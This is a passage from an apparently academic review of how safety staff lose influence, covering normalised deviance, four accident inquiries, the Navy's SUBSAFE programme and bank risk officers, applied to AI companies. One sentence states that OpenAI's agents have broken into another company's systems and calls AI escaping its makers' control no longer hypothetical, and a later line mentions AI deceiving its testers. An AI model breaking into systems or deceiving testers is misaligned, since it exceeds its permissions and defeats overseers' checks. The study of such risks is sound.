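A simpler explanation, that managers know about the danger and choose profit, fits some cases better than others. Researchers call such a manager an "amoral calculator", and Vaughan reviewed the evidence for this view in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998). Executives in the electrical equipment industry admitted they had known their price-fixing was illegal, and Ford documents compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto car with a monetary value for the lives at stake. But one researcher found a careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies.

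Vaughan also found repeated evidence that organisations under financial strain break more rules. This does not show whether they drift into breaking rules or calculate that it is worthwhile, because strain could as easily lead to either.

Vaughan had expected to find misconduct at NASA. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident had reported that managers broke safety rules, and she chose the three most controversial cases to study closely. More than a year into the project, she discovered that the managers had followed NASA's rules. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalled, "My hypothesis went into the trash can, and I started over." She concluded that the accident resulted from mistake rather than misconduct.

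Her experience suggests what to look for in other organisations:

| Evidence | If managers knowingly trade safety for profit | If deviance has become normal |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | They break or evade rules they know | They follow the rules, including the procedures for exceptions |
| Documents from before the accident | They compare expected harm with money or time | They explain on technical grounds why the risk is acceptable |
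| Bad news | They hide it from superiors or regulators | They record it openly and treat it as routine |
| Higher penalties | They become more careful | They change little, because they do not think they are taking a serious risk |

The documents have to date from before the accident, since afterwards everyone has a reason to remember things differently. Even these documents can mislead, because a manager who expects a lawsuit may write only about technical matters, and one who suspects bad news may avoid asking for it.

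Vaughan found that NASA's managers did not break the rules in the cases she checked, but this doesn't settle whether they put the schedule first, because rules can leave a lot of room to do that. The managers went ahead with the launch after hearing engineers object, so they knew that somebody thought it was dangerous.

A company can contain both kinds of behaviour. Executives might set a launch date knowing that it will leave less time for testing, while the testers sincerely come to believe that a shorter test is good enough. In that case, larger fines might influence the executives, but the testers would need more time and a clearer standard.

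### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Marginalising a safety team matters less if the team could not have prevented the accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. In these systems, parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow, and are so tightly coupled that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow concluded that society should give up some of these technologies, including nuclear power.

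Other researchers looked for organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) summarises their habits. Staff treat small irregularities as information about the system, check one another's work, and investigate failures to improve the system rather than to find someone to blame. Everyone shares responsibility for safety, but it is clear who makes each decision.

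The two sides disagree about whether organisation can overcome the two features Perrow described. Perrow argued that backup systems add complexity and so create new ways to fail. He also thought the two features require contradictory ways of working, because unexpected interactions require people on the spot to use their judgement, while tight coupling requires strict central control. The reliability researchers replied that good organisations switch between central control and local judgement, following the hierarchy in routine work and giving authority in a crisis to whoever knows most.

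The disagreement is partly about time. A system with a 1 percent yearly risk of disaster has a 39 percent chance of at least one disaster in 50 years, compared with 5 percent if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent. Perrow would be right that neither system is safe for ever, and the reliability researchers would be right that organisation matters a great deal. But a low rate is less reassuring if a single accident would be irreversible.

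High-reliability organisations also have advantages that a company building a new kind of AI lacks. An aircraft carrier's crew repeats the same operations thousands of times and soon learns when it has made a mistake. An AI company changes its product every few months, and it can't learn from its worst possible accident because that accident has never happened.

### Two applications to AI

Barkett and colleagues apply this tradition to AI companies and identify four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight. They argue that all four are now operating at once in these companies, most of which are little more than a decade old.

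In Barkett and colleagues' account, test scores and launches without a catastrophe create false assurance and make it harder to demand stricter standards for the next model. Oversight is weak because companies write, run and enforce most of the tests meant to restrain them. The researchers compare this with the 737 MAX, for which Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the US aviation regulator. The comparison is less exact now that OpenAI voluntarily admits outside assessors.

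Barkett and colleagues' claim that the burden of proof in AI has shifted just as it did at NASA rests partly on thin evidence. The works they cite include Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical model of a race and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, neither of which is based on observed launch decisions at an AI company. OpenAI's rules still formally put some of the burden on those who want to launch, since a model that crosses a danger threshold needs a written account of its safeguards. To show that the burden has shifted in practice, researchers would need records of what happened when the evidence was unclear.

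Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to report to someone outside the chain of command that is under pressure to launch, and to have the power to stop a release. Managers would have to answer safety objections in writing. A staged release would advance only if there was positive evidence that it was safe, rather than by default unless someone proved a danger.

Kroll and colleagues reach some of the same conclusions but reject the idea of a simple causal chain. In their view, accidents come from combinations of conditions, and a system can fail even when every part works as intended. They argue that AI developers mistake good performance scores for safety, which also depends on the people and organisations that build and use a model.

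If they are right, the six links from optional safety to catastrophe describe one possible route, and repairing one link would not make a company safe. The links could also combine without occurring in order. A company might lose its best safety researchers and release a more autonomous model in the same month, for unrelated reasons, and the combination could put it in danger.

In one of their examples, a risk team weakened its own warning. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test showing that rising interest rates would damage the bank's bond holdings, then changed core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and a run by depositors destroyed it. Tracking the department's staff and budget would not reveal this kind of change.

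Kroll and colleagues are also sceptical of official critics. In experiments, people appointed to argue the other side have little effect if everyone knows they are playing a part. A real critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. It also helps if the organisation has agreed in advance which concerns will be decisive.

The technology industry has a working example of staff who can delay a release. Engineers who keep large websites running often have an "error budget", an amount of failure that management has agreed to tolerate. When a service has used up its budget, the engineers can delay new features. Executives can usually overrule them, but the process is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. The arrangement works partly because downtime is easy to measure and hurts the company itself, whereas neither is true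 of a small chance that a model helps someone build a weapon.

Kroll and colleagues reject the focus on existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future, because they think it distracts from harms that arise in particular systems. One example is a hospital algorithm that used past spending to estimate medical need and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. Their warning about attention is reasonable, but it does not show that existential risk is small. Their own method, which starts with a loss that people want to avoid and works back to the conditions that could produce it, applies to losses of any size. OpenAI's agents have also broken into another company's systems, so autonomous AI that escapes its makers' control is no longer only hypothetical.

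### How far the analogy holds

Barkett and colleagues concede that they cannot prove their case, because the full evidence of drift appears only after a disaster. They chose their three historical cases, Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX, for the quality of the records, not to show how often drift ends in disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But those studies applied the idea of normalised deviance, so they were likely to find it, and the review can't show how common the problem is.

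Another difference is that an engineer can measure the damage to a rubber seal after each flight and see whether it is getting worse, whereas with an AI model it is often unclear whether an odd result is a warning or ordinary behaviour. Barkett and colleagues think this uncertainty makes the danger greater, because people cannot correct a problem they cannot see. It also makes their theory harder to test, because an outsider cannot easily distinguish a company that is ignoring warnings from one that has correctly dismissed a false alarm.

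Normalisation of deviance also requires a norm to deviate from. Aircraft makers have decades of shared standards, while AI companies are still writing theirs. Barkett and colleagues reply that risky practice can then become the standard. That may be true, but it is a different process and needs different evidence. The best available norms are the companies' own policies, which at least let outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did.

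AI companies know far more about this kind of failure than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. They employ large safety teams, and some of their leaders speak publicly about catastrophe. Barkett and colleagues argue that this awareness does not help if a company's structure stays the same, but they admit that this claim is easier to assert than to verify.

AI safety researchers may also get managers to listen by threatening to leave. Kroll and colleagues note that companies compete fiercely for AI experts, who can and do move when they think an employer is not serious about safety. Once these researchers leave, though, the company has fewer people who would object to the next launch.

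## Accident inquiries: Challenger, Columbia, Texas City and the Boeing 737 MAX

After a disaster, official investigators can question managers and read memos that outsiders would normally never see. They can establish who knew about a danger and whom they told, which adds evidence from real cases to organisational theories about how safety staff could lose influence. The records are especially full for the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, the explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

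### Challenger: the safety staff nobody mentioned

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber O-ring seal in a joint of one of its two booster rockets. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed that work.

Members of the Rogers Commission, which President Reagan set up to investigate the Challenger accident, noticed after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20, one of whom spent a quarter of the time on the shuttle's reliability and quality and another a tenth. At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. The safety workforce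 there shrank while the number of flights grew, apparently because NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" and expected routine flights to need less checking.

Safety staff also lost information, partly because of their own actions. Until 1983, the managers of each part of the shuttle had to report safety problems and trends to the programme office at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. NASA then dropped most of this requirement. The centre's director of safety had submitted the change, and later described it as an attempt to streamline the system.

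As a result, few people could see how fast the seals were getting worse. In the first nine flights, NASA found one damaged O-ring in the type of joint that later failed. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half the flights had such damage. Marshall's head of reliability and quality told the Rogers Commission that NASA had the figures and that, once someone assembled them properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you," but nobody had done so. The likely cause was a safety check. NASA had doubled the air pressure it used to test the joints for leaks, and the higher pressure sometimes blew holes in the putty that protected the seals. In 1985, managers assured the head of spaceflight in Washington that the higher pressure would reduce the damage.

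NASA had a formal way to stop a launch over such a problem. After severe damage to a seal in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, placed a launch constraint on later flights. He then waived it six times in a row. Mulloy had the power to stop a launch, but he was also responsible for delivering the boosters on time. The Rogers Commission found that the shuttle's programme manager and the head of spaceflight knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers, although NASA's rules required Mulloy's office to report the constraint.

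NASA had flown nine missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986, and aimed for 24 a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission concluded that even nine had strained the system. Some staff at the Kennedy Space Center were working 72 hours a week or more. Three weeks before the Challenger accident, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen minutes before another shuttle was due to lift off.

### The night before the launch

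On 27 January, engineers at Thiokol learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had pushed more soot past the seals on that flight than on any other. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the seals were at least as warm as 53°F.

Marshall's managers objected. One of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. Thiokol's staff then left the call to confer. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, and according to Boisjoly no engineer spoke in favor of it. A senior manager told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and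 put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision, and after about half an hour Thiokol recommended the launch.

Lund's explanation to the Rogers Commission is the clearest evidence that the burden of proof had reversed. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night its staff were instead trying to show that the motor would fail, and Lund said, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Nobody could have proved that the motor would fail. Boisjoly had been trying to get more data on cold seals since October and had to admit that he could not quantify the danger. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that a proof that every such seal would fail would have been wrong, since five of them held.

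Marshall's managers remembered the discussion differently. Hardy testified that it was a normal technical exchange in which anyone could speak, and nobody objected when a Marshall manager asked at the end whether anyone disagreed. The evidence on temperature was also mixed, because soot had passed a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C). The commission nevertheless concluded that Thiokol had changed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

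Hardy's promise not to launch against Thiokol's advice had given the company something close to a veto. Thiokol withdrew its own objection under questioning, so Marshall did not need to take that veto away. A withdrawn objection is harder to detect from outside than a dismissal or a change of rules. If Challenger had landed safely, the main formal record of the dispute would have been a signed fax from Thiokol recommending the launch.

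Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call. Later that night, Mulloy phoned the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, about bad weather for the ships that recovered the boosters, but did not mention the argument over the seals. He considered it a matter for managers at his own level, who had already settled it. This fits Vaughan's conclusion that managers were following NASA's rules as they understood them. The launch director did not know about the 53°F limit, so he could not consider it when deciding whether to launch. He told the commission that he would not have launched if he had known, but he said this after seven people had died, so it is weak evidence of what he would have done.

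### Columbia: the images nobody took

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and struck its left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got into the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the shuttle's design rules forbade the tank to shed foam, and engineers at first thought foam loss dangerous. But shuttles kept returning despite it, and over 22 years managers came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. When foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster in October 2002, they approved the next launch, restating old arguments to justify it. The head of Columbia's mission management team reread that reasoning while Columbia was in orbit and called it "lousy"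 in an email.

The Columbia board calculated that the shuttle programme lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in the decade before the accident. The programme's workforce fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002, and the number of NASA's own employees on it fell by more than half. NASA was also rushing to deliver a part of the International Space Station by a fixed date. NASA's leaders denied that any of this had made flying more dangerous. One told Congress in September 2001 that NASA had cut the shuttle's risk by a factor of more than five.

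Each NASA programme decided how much safety work to buy from the agency's centres, so its budget paid the people who were supposed to challenge it. The shuttle's programme manager, who was responsible for its overall safety, had a safety staff of one. An official at Johnson Space Center held four safety roles at different levels of the organisation and had to assess his own work independently. The Columbia board found that safety staff could either rubber-stamp the engineers' analysis or try to win an argument in a meeting against people who nearly always had more information.

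Better pictures might have shown whether the wing was damaged. Launch cameras had failed to get a clear view of the impact, one of them because of a badly maintained lens. The board linked the decline of NASA's launch tracking to cuts in money and camera staff, in a passage reproduced by Spaceflight Now. Without a clear view of the impact, the group that analysed the launch film wanted images of Columbia in orbit. The group's chairman asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy, to look into using secret military equipment, and Hale pursued the request on the fifth day of the flight, according to NASA (2013).

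NASA never obtained the requested images. The New York Times (2003) reported, before the board published its findings, that NASA had officially withdrawn one informal request and that a senior official had turned down an offer of help. Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, said she never learned of the requests. The board found that programme leaders had decided the strike was only a maintenance problem long before anyone analysed it, and that they spent at least as much time enforcing procedure as asking why people wanted the images.

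The engineers assessing the damage then had to show that Columbia was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The Columbia board wrote that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof", as it had before Challenger. The engineers used a computer model to estimate the damage, but the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. The people who ran the model had recently taken over from a more experienced team, a transfer that the programme had predicted would increase risk. Their first briefing lasted 40 minutes but had been reduced to a three-minute item by the time it reached the mission management team.

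The board's chairman acknowledged to Congress that it was uncertain whether pictures would have saved the crew, according to the journalist Tim Furniss. Managers told the board that they could have done nothing anyway, but they had not studied the question, so they had no good reason to refuse the pictures.

### Why the reforms after Challenger had not held

The Rogers Commission had recommended a new safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA, enough staff, and independence from the programmes. NASA created an office in July 1986, within weeks of the commission's report. But the office set policy and did not run the safety work. The safety staff at each centre still reported to that centre and got most of their funding from the projects they oversaw.

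The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in 1990 that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation. It suggested paying for one centrally, but NASA never did. In 1996 NASA began to hand much of the shuttle's operation, including safety responsibilities, to a single contractor, and the programme eventually cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. A review team warned in 1999 that the programme was using past success to justify more risk. In 2002 a task force proposed an independent safety body that could stop any launch because it would hold one of three "keys" to it. The Columbia board found that no such body was in place when Columbia flew a few months later.

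One explanation is that NASA never fully carried out the most important reform. It added an office but left the money and most of the authority where they were. A second is that budget cuts weakened what remained. A third is that people learned too specific a lesson from Challenger. Managers watched the engines and boosters closely afterwards, and the board thought this made foam damage seem less important.

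The board also blamed NASA's culture, which it described as overconfident and resistant to criticism. The long list of reviews that NASA received and largely ignored is evidence for this. But culture is a less useful explanation than funding, because it is hard to say in advance what would show that a culture had changed, whereas anyone could have checked in 1987 who paid the safety staff.

The reforms may still have done some good. The shuttle flew 87 missions between its return to flight in 1988 and the loss of Columbia. If the risk of losing a shuttle had still been 1 in 25 per flight, a crude estimate based on Challenger, the chance of 87 safe flights would have been about 3 percent (0.96⁸⁷). The shuttle had probably become safer, though possibly because of the redesigned boosters rather than the new safety office. Outside oversight was also fallible. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory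 Panel reviewed the 1996 contract and concluded that it had not created unacceptable risks.

### Texas City: measuring the wrong kind of safety

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Those who died were in or near temporary office trailers that BP had placed close to the unit.

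The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates such accidents, found in its 2007 final report that cost-cutting, production pressure and a failure to invest had weakened safety at the refinery over several years. In 1999, BP had told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 percent, and it set another 25 percent target for 2005. Important equipment at the unit was in poor condition. One instrument gave operators a false reading of the liquid level, and an alarm that should have warned them did not sound. BP had also passed up chances to replace the old vent system with a flare, which burns escaping gas safely.

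Meanwhile, managers took the refinery's low rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was safe. A separate panel under the former secretary of state James Baker, which BP set up at the Chemical Safety Board's request, found the same mistake across BP's US refineries. Most workplace injuries come from falls, tools and vehicles. A refinery can reduce these while its alarms and pressure vessels deteriorate, because a major explosion is too rare to affect the injury rate until it happens. This is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, with the added danger that BP treated its injury rate as a measure of the risk of a major accident.

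The Baker panel also found that BP's refining business had no senior leader devoted to preventing fires, explosions and leaks, but it could not determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to cut costs. The two inquiries give strong evidence that safety lacked resources, but do not settle whether executives knew what they were risking.

### Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator inside the company

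Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

After Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320, Boeing responded with the 737 MAX, a modified 737. Modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and could spare airlines expensive simulator training for their pilots. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added the MCAS software to compensate. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft and made it rely on a single sensor. Barkett and colleagues note that an assessment had judged each change acceptable. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing also argued to regulators that a similar system had worked well on a military tanker, although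 the two versions differed in important ways.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report on the crashes in September 2020. The report cites a November 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did certification work for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Among respondents, 39 percent said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey includes no earlier figure for comparison, and people who felt pressure may have been more or less likely to answer. Still, when this many employees fear the consequences of reporting pressure, managers should expect some of it to go unreported.

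Important information also did not reach the FAA. In a simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own engineers after Boeing objected to their conclusions. One dispute was over whether debris from a damaged engine could cut the 737 MAX's rudder cables. This is good evidence that the engineers lacked authority, but it does not show that giving them more would have prevented the crashes, because the cables had nothing to do with MCAS.

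The Boeing case also only partly fits the first link in the chain, that safety is optional. Boeing could not legally sell the aircraft without certification, but a mandatory check is weaker when the company's own staff do much of it.

### SUBSAFE and the power to say no

The Columbia board looked for organisations that had handled similar dangers better, and one of its examples was the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme. The Navy started it two months after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard in April 1963. SUBSAFE is meant to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure the crew can surface if water gets in.

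Three parties share control in the Navy's SUBSAFE programme. A programme manager looks after cost and schedule, a separate technical authority owns the safety requirements, and another organisation checks that each submarine meets them. The Columbia board explained that both of the others must approve any exception the programme manager wants, so the manager cannot use a deadline to override a refusal. When SUBSAFE began, the Navy restricted how deep a submarine could dive and how it could manoeuvre until it had passed an independent recertification.

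At NASA, by contrast, the shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget, the safety requirements and the waivers. The shuttle had 4,222 components whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. The board recommended a technical authority that would have sole power to grant waivers, get its funding directly from headquarters, and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

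The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. It has never lost a certified submarine. Luck can hardly explain the drop in losses, but SUBSAFE may not be the only cause, because submarines, navigation and training all improved over the same period.

Another of the Columbia board's examples is the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that is not bound by launch schedules or budgets. It checks US Air Force rockets and certifies in writing that they are ready. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches the corporation checked and 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The difference is probably not all due to the checks, because the Air Force may also have used more reliable rockets or spent more on each launch.

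These arrangements give safety staff more power than OpenAI's advisory group has over launches, but SUBSAFE would be hard for AI companies to copy. It guards against one well-understood danger, and the Navy can specify what makes a pipe or valve safe. Nobody can yet do that for an AI system that might deceive its testers. An AI company that delays a launch may also lose customers to a rival, a pressure the Navy doesn't face when it keeps a submarine in port.

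### Which links the inquiries document

| Link in the chain | Challenger | Columbia | Texas City | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is optional | Partly: NASA could waive its own launch constraints | Partly: NASA could waive its own requirements | No: the law required precautions | No: certification was compulsory, though Boeing staff did much of it |
| Competition raises the cost of safety | Schedule pressure, with customers waiting | Schedule and budget pressure | Pressure to cut costs | Yes: a race with Airbus |
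| Resources shrink | Yes: fewer safety staff as flights increased | Yes: large cuts in money and staff | Yes: repeated cost targets | Less clear |
| Safety staff lose authority | Absent from key decisions | Dependent on the programme for money | No senior leader for major hazards in refining | Inspectors under pressure, FAA engineers overruled |
| Warnings become acceptable | Yes: damaged seals | Yes: foam strikes | Yes: faulty equipment stayed in use | Partly: a worrying test did not reach the regulator |
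| Failure is irreversible | No: flights resumed after 32 months | No: flights resumed in 2005 | No: the refinery reopened | No: the aircraft returned to service |

The evidence is strongest for the middle of the causal chain. Only the Boeing inquiry documents competition with a close commercial rival as the main source of pressure. In the other cases, the pressure came from fixed budgets and ambitious schedules, so ending the competition between AI companies would not necessarily protect their safety staff. People died in every case, but the organisation survived and could apply what it had learned.

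### What accident cases cannot show

Because investigators know the outcome, they can pick out the memo that turned out to be right from thousands that did not matter, which makes the decision to ignore it look reckless. The shuttle had 4,222 critical components, so a manager in 2002 had many possible disasters to worry about, and foam did not stand out among them. The Columbia board acknowledged that it was judging the foam problem in hindsight.

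Inquiries also influence one another. Vaughan was among the experts who advised the Columbia board, and its members knew her account of Challenger. The board's finding that NASA had "normalized" foam strikes therefore does not confirm her theory fully independently, but the emails, budgets and organisation charts it collected do not depend on her theory.

A more serious problem is that nobody holds an inquiry when nothing goes wrong. Imagine 1,000 companies, 400 of which have sidelined their safety staff. Suppose this makes no difference, and 2 percent of companies in both groups have a disaster. Investigators will still find sidelined safety staff at 8 of the 20 companies that had disasters, and will probably blame the sidelining. Now suppose that sidelining safety staff triples the risk, to 6 percent. Even then, 376 of the 400 companies will have no disaster, and nobody will write a report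 about them. Investigators can't tell which of these two cases is true from accident inquiries alone.

The argument over Challenger's seals contained the same error. It focused on two flights with soot past the seals, one cold and one warm, which made temperature seem unimportant. Temperature looks important once the flights without damage are included. Seals had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest was about 0.3 percent. Comparisons across many firms likewise have to include the ones where safety staff lost influence and no accident followed.

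## Statistics and experiments: do weaker safety functions lead to more accidents?

Banks are well suited to such a comparison. Publicly traded American banks have to disclose who their senior managers are and how much the best paid earn, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 hit some banks much harder than others. A bank's risk managers also do a job much like that of safety staff. They look for ways the bank could lose a lot of money, and try to restrain colleagues whose bonuses depend on taking risks.

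### Risk officers at American banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk management of 72 large American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) for each year from 1994 to 2009. Together they held 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Four of the score's six parts describe the chief risk officer, who oversees risk across the whole bank, and the other two describe the board's risk committee.

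| Part of the score | Average across banks and years |
|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer | 80.6% |
| The risk officer is an executive officer of the company | 40.2% |
| The risk officer is among the five best-paid executives | 20.5% |
| The risk officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's | 31.3% |
| At least one independent director on the risk committee has worked in finance | 30.7% |
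| The committee met more often than the average for all banks | 43.9% |

The score therefore measures the risk officer's standing as well as whether the post exists. Pay is the least precise part, because companies only have to disclose the pay of their five best-paid executives. If the risk officer was not one of them, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed a salary just below that of the fifth-best-paid executive.

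Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's "tail risk" as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. For the average bank, it was 4.7 percent. Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits during the crisis. Tail risk was 10.6 percent lower for banks that scored one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the gap between a middling bank and one that outscores five-sixths of the others. They warn against relying on the exact size of these crisis effects, because the banks may have differed in ways that the data do not show.

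It is also unclear how the risk officers would have achieved this. Higher-scoring banks seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, which would be the obvious explanation, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the especially large holdings of the biggest banks.

### Do cautious banks choose strong risk officers?

A cautious bank might avoid big risks and also give its risk officer a senior position. The officer's position would then be a sign of the bank's caution and might not itself reduce risk. But banks that plan to take large risks might hire strong risk officers because they need them, which would make the officers look less useful than they are.

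Ellul and Yerramilli studied how banks reacted to the Russian financial crisis of 1998. If banks adjusted their controls to their risks, those that suffered most should have strengthened their risk management most. They did not, and their risk management scores in later years were lower than other banks'. This suggests that banks have lasting habits of caution or boldness, so the worry about cautious banks is serious.

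The researchers first responded by comparing each bank with itself over time. A culture that stayed the same for fifteen years couldn't explain why a bank's shares became less risky after its score rose. A rise of one standard deviation in the score was associated with a 13.2 percent fall in tail risk the following year. For an average bank, this would mean that its shares fell by about 4.1 percent on its worst days instead of 4.7 percent.

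But a bank's appetite for risk can also change. After a bad year, a board might cut the bank's risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score in later years from the average change in score between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size, which shouldn't reflect the bank's own appetite for risk. Banks with higher predicted scores also had lower tail risk. A further test that accounted for each bank's risk in earlier years gave the same result.

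Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in appetite for risk cannot entirely explain their findings. This caution is justified, because their test using similar banks works only if those banks have no other connection with the bank's later risk. Banks of the same size may have entered the same new businesses after Congress loosened banking rules in 1999. It is also hard to tell from the study which part of risk management matters. When the researchers compared each bank with itself over time and looked separately at the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board committee, neither was significantly linked to tail risk.

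### When the law creates the job

A law that forces banks to appoint risk officers allows a better test of cause and effect, because the banks don't choose whether to appoint them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and its accompanying rules required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data from 2005 to 2015 to compare banks that had to change with banks that already complied.

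Risk fell in both groups after 2010, and the new committees made no detectable difference. Banks that had to appoint a risk officer became riskier relative to the others, by 23 percent of the typical bank's share-price volatility, but that effect disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. They also compared banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold, and again found no effect of the committees.

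These results contradict Ellul and Yerramilli less than they seem to. Only 14 of the banks had to create a committee and only four had to appoint a risk officer, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Risk had also risen more during the crisis at the banks that already complied, which made the comparison uneven. More importantly, Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether a bank had a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli also measured how senior the officer was. A bank can obey the law by appointing someone with no power. Balasubramanyan and colleagues offer this as one explanation for their results, though they add that bank supervisors might notice.

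A risk officer with influence could also use it to increase risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, argues that chief risk officers encouraged banks to buy new and complex derivatives because the officers wanted the highest return for a given amount of risk. Pernell said in an American Sociological Association press release that risk officers cut the financial cushions that protected banks from mistakes and used derivatives to raise risk to the allowed limit. Other managers may also have become less careful because they thought someone else was now managing risk.

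A safety function may not always push for caution. A bank's risk officer, for example, may have gained a high salary and a seat among the executives by helping the bank make money.

### Financial pressure and accidents

Researchers who study other industries usually cannot observe how much authority safety staff have, so they test whether financial pressure is associated with accidents. Their studies don't test whether the pressure leads to accidents by reducing that authority.

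In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Because accidents cost money and could themselves lower profits, Rose compared each year's accidents with the airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the year before. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents per flight. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

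This first estimate was imprecise. If profits made no difference, a result that large could still arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. But when Rose compared each airline with its own average, the effect was larger and the estimate more precise. This is evidence against the idea that good managers simply run airlines that are both profitable and safe. Rose had no usable data on maintenance or training, so the study does not show what the less profitable airlines did differently.

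The effect was two to three times as large among the smaller airlines, while profits had no clear effect on accidents at the largest ones. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may raise money more easily, or that the Federal Aviation Administration may inspect them more closely.

Rose also looked at incidents, which are dangerous events that stop short of serious injury or damage. They were about thirty times as common as accidents, which allows more precise estimates, and they were strongly linked to low profits at small and medium-sized airlines. But incident figures depend on what airlines choose to report, so a careful airline that reports everything can look worse than a careless one. After adjustment for other differences, international flights had only 1 to 5 percent of the incidents expected on domestic flights, probably in part because unreported ones were harder for the regulator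 to notice.

There is much more data on workplace injuries. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched injury records from individual American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the accounts of the companies that owned them. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, the injury rate at its workplaces rose the following year by 5.6 percent of the average rate. Injuries bad enough to keep someone off work for a day rose by 6.5 percent.

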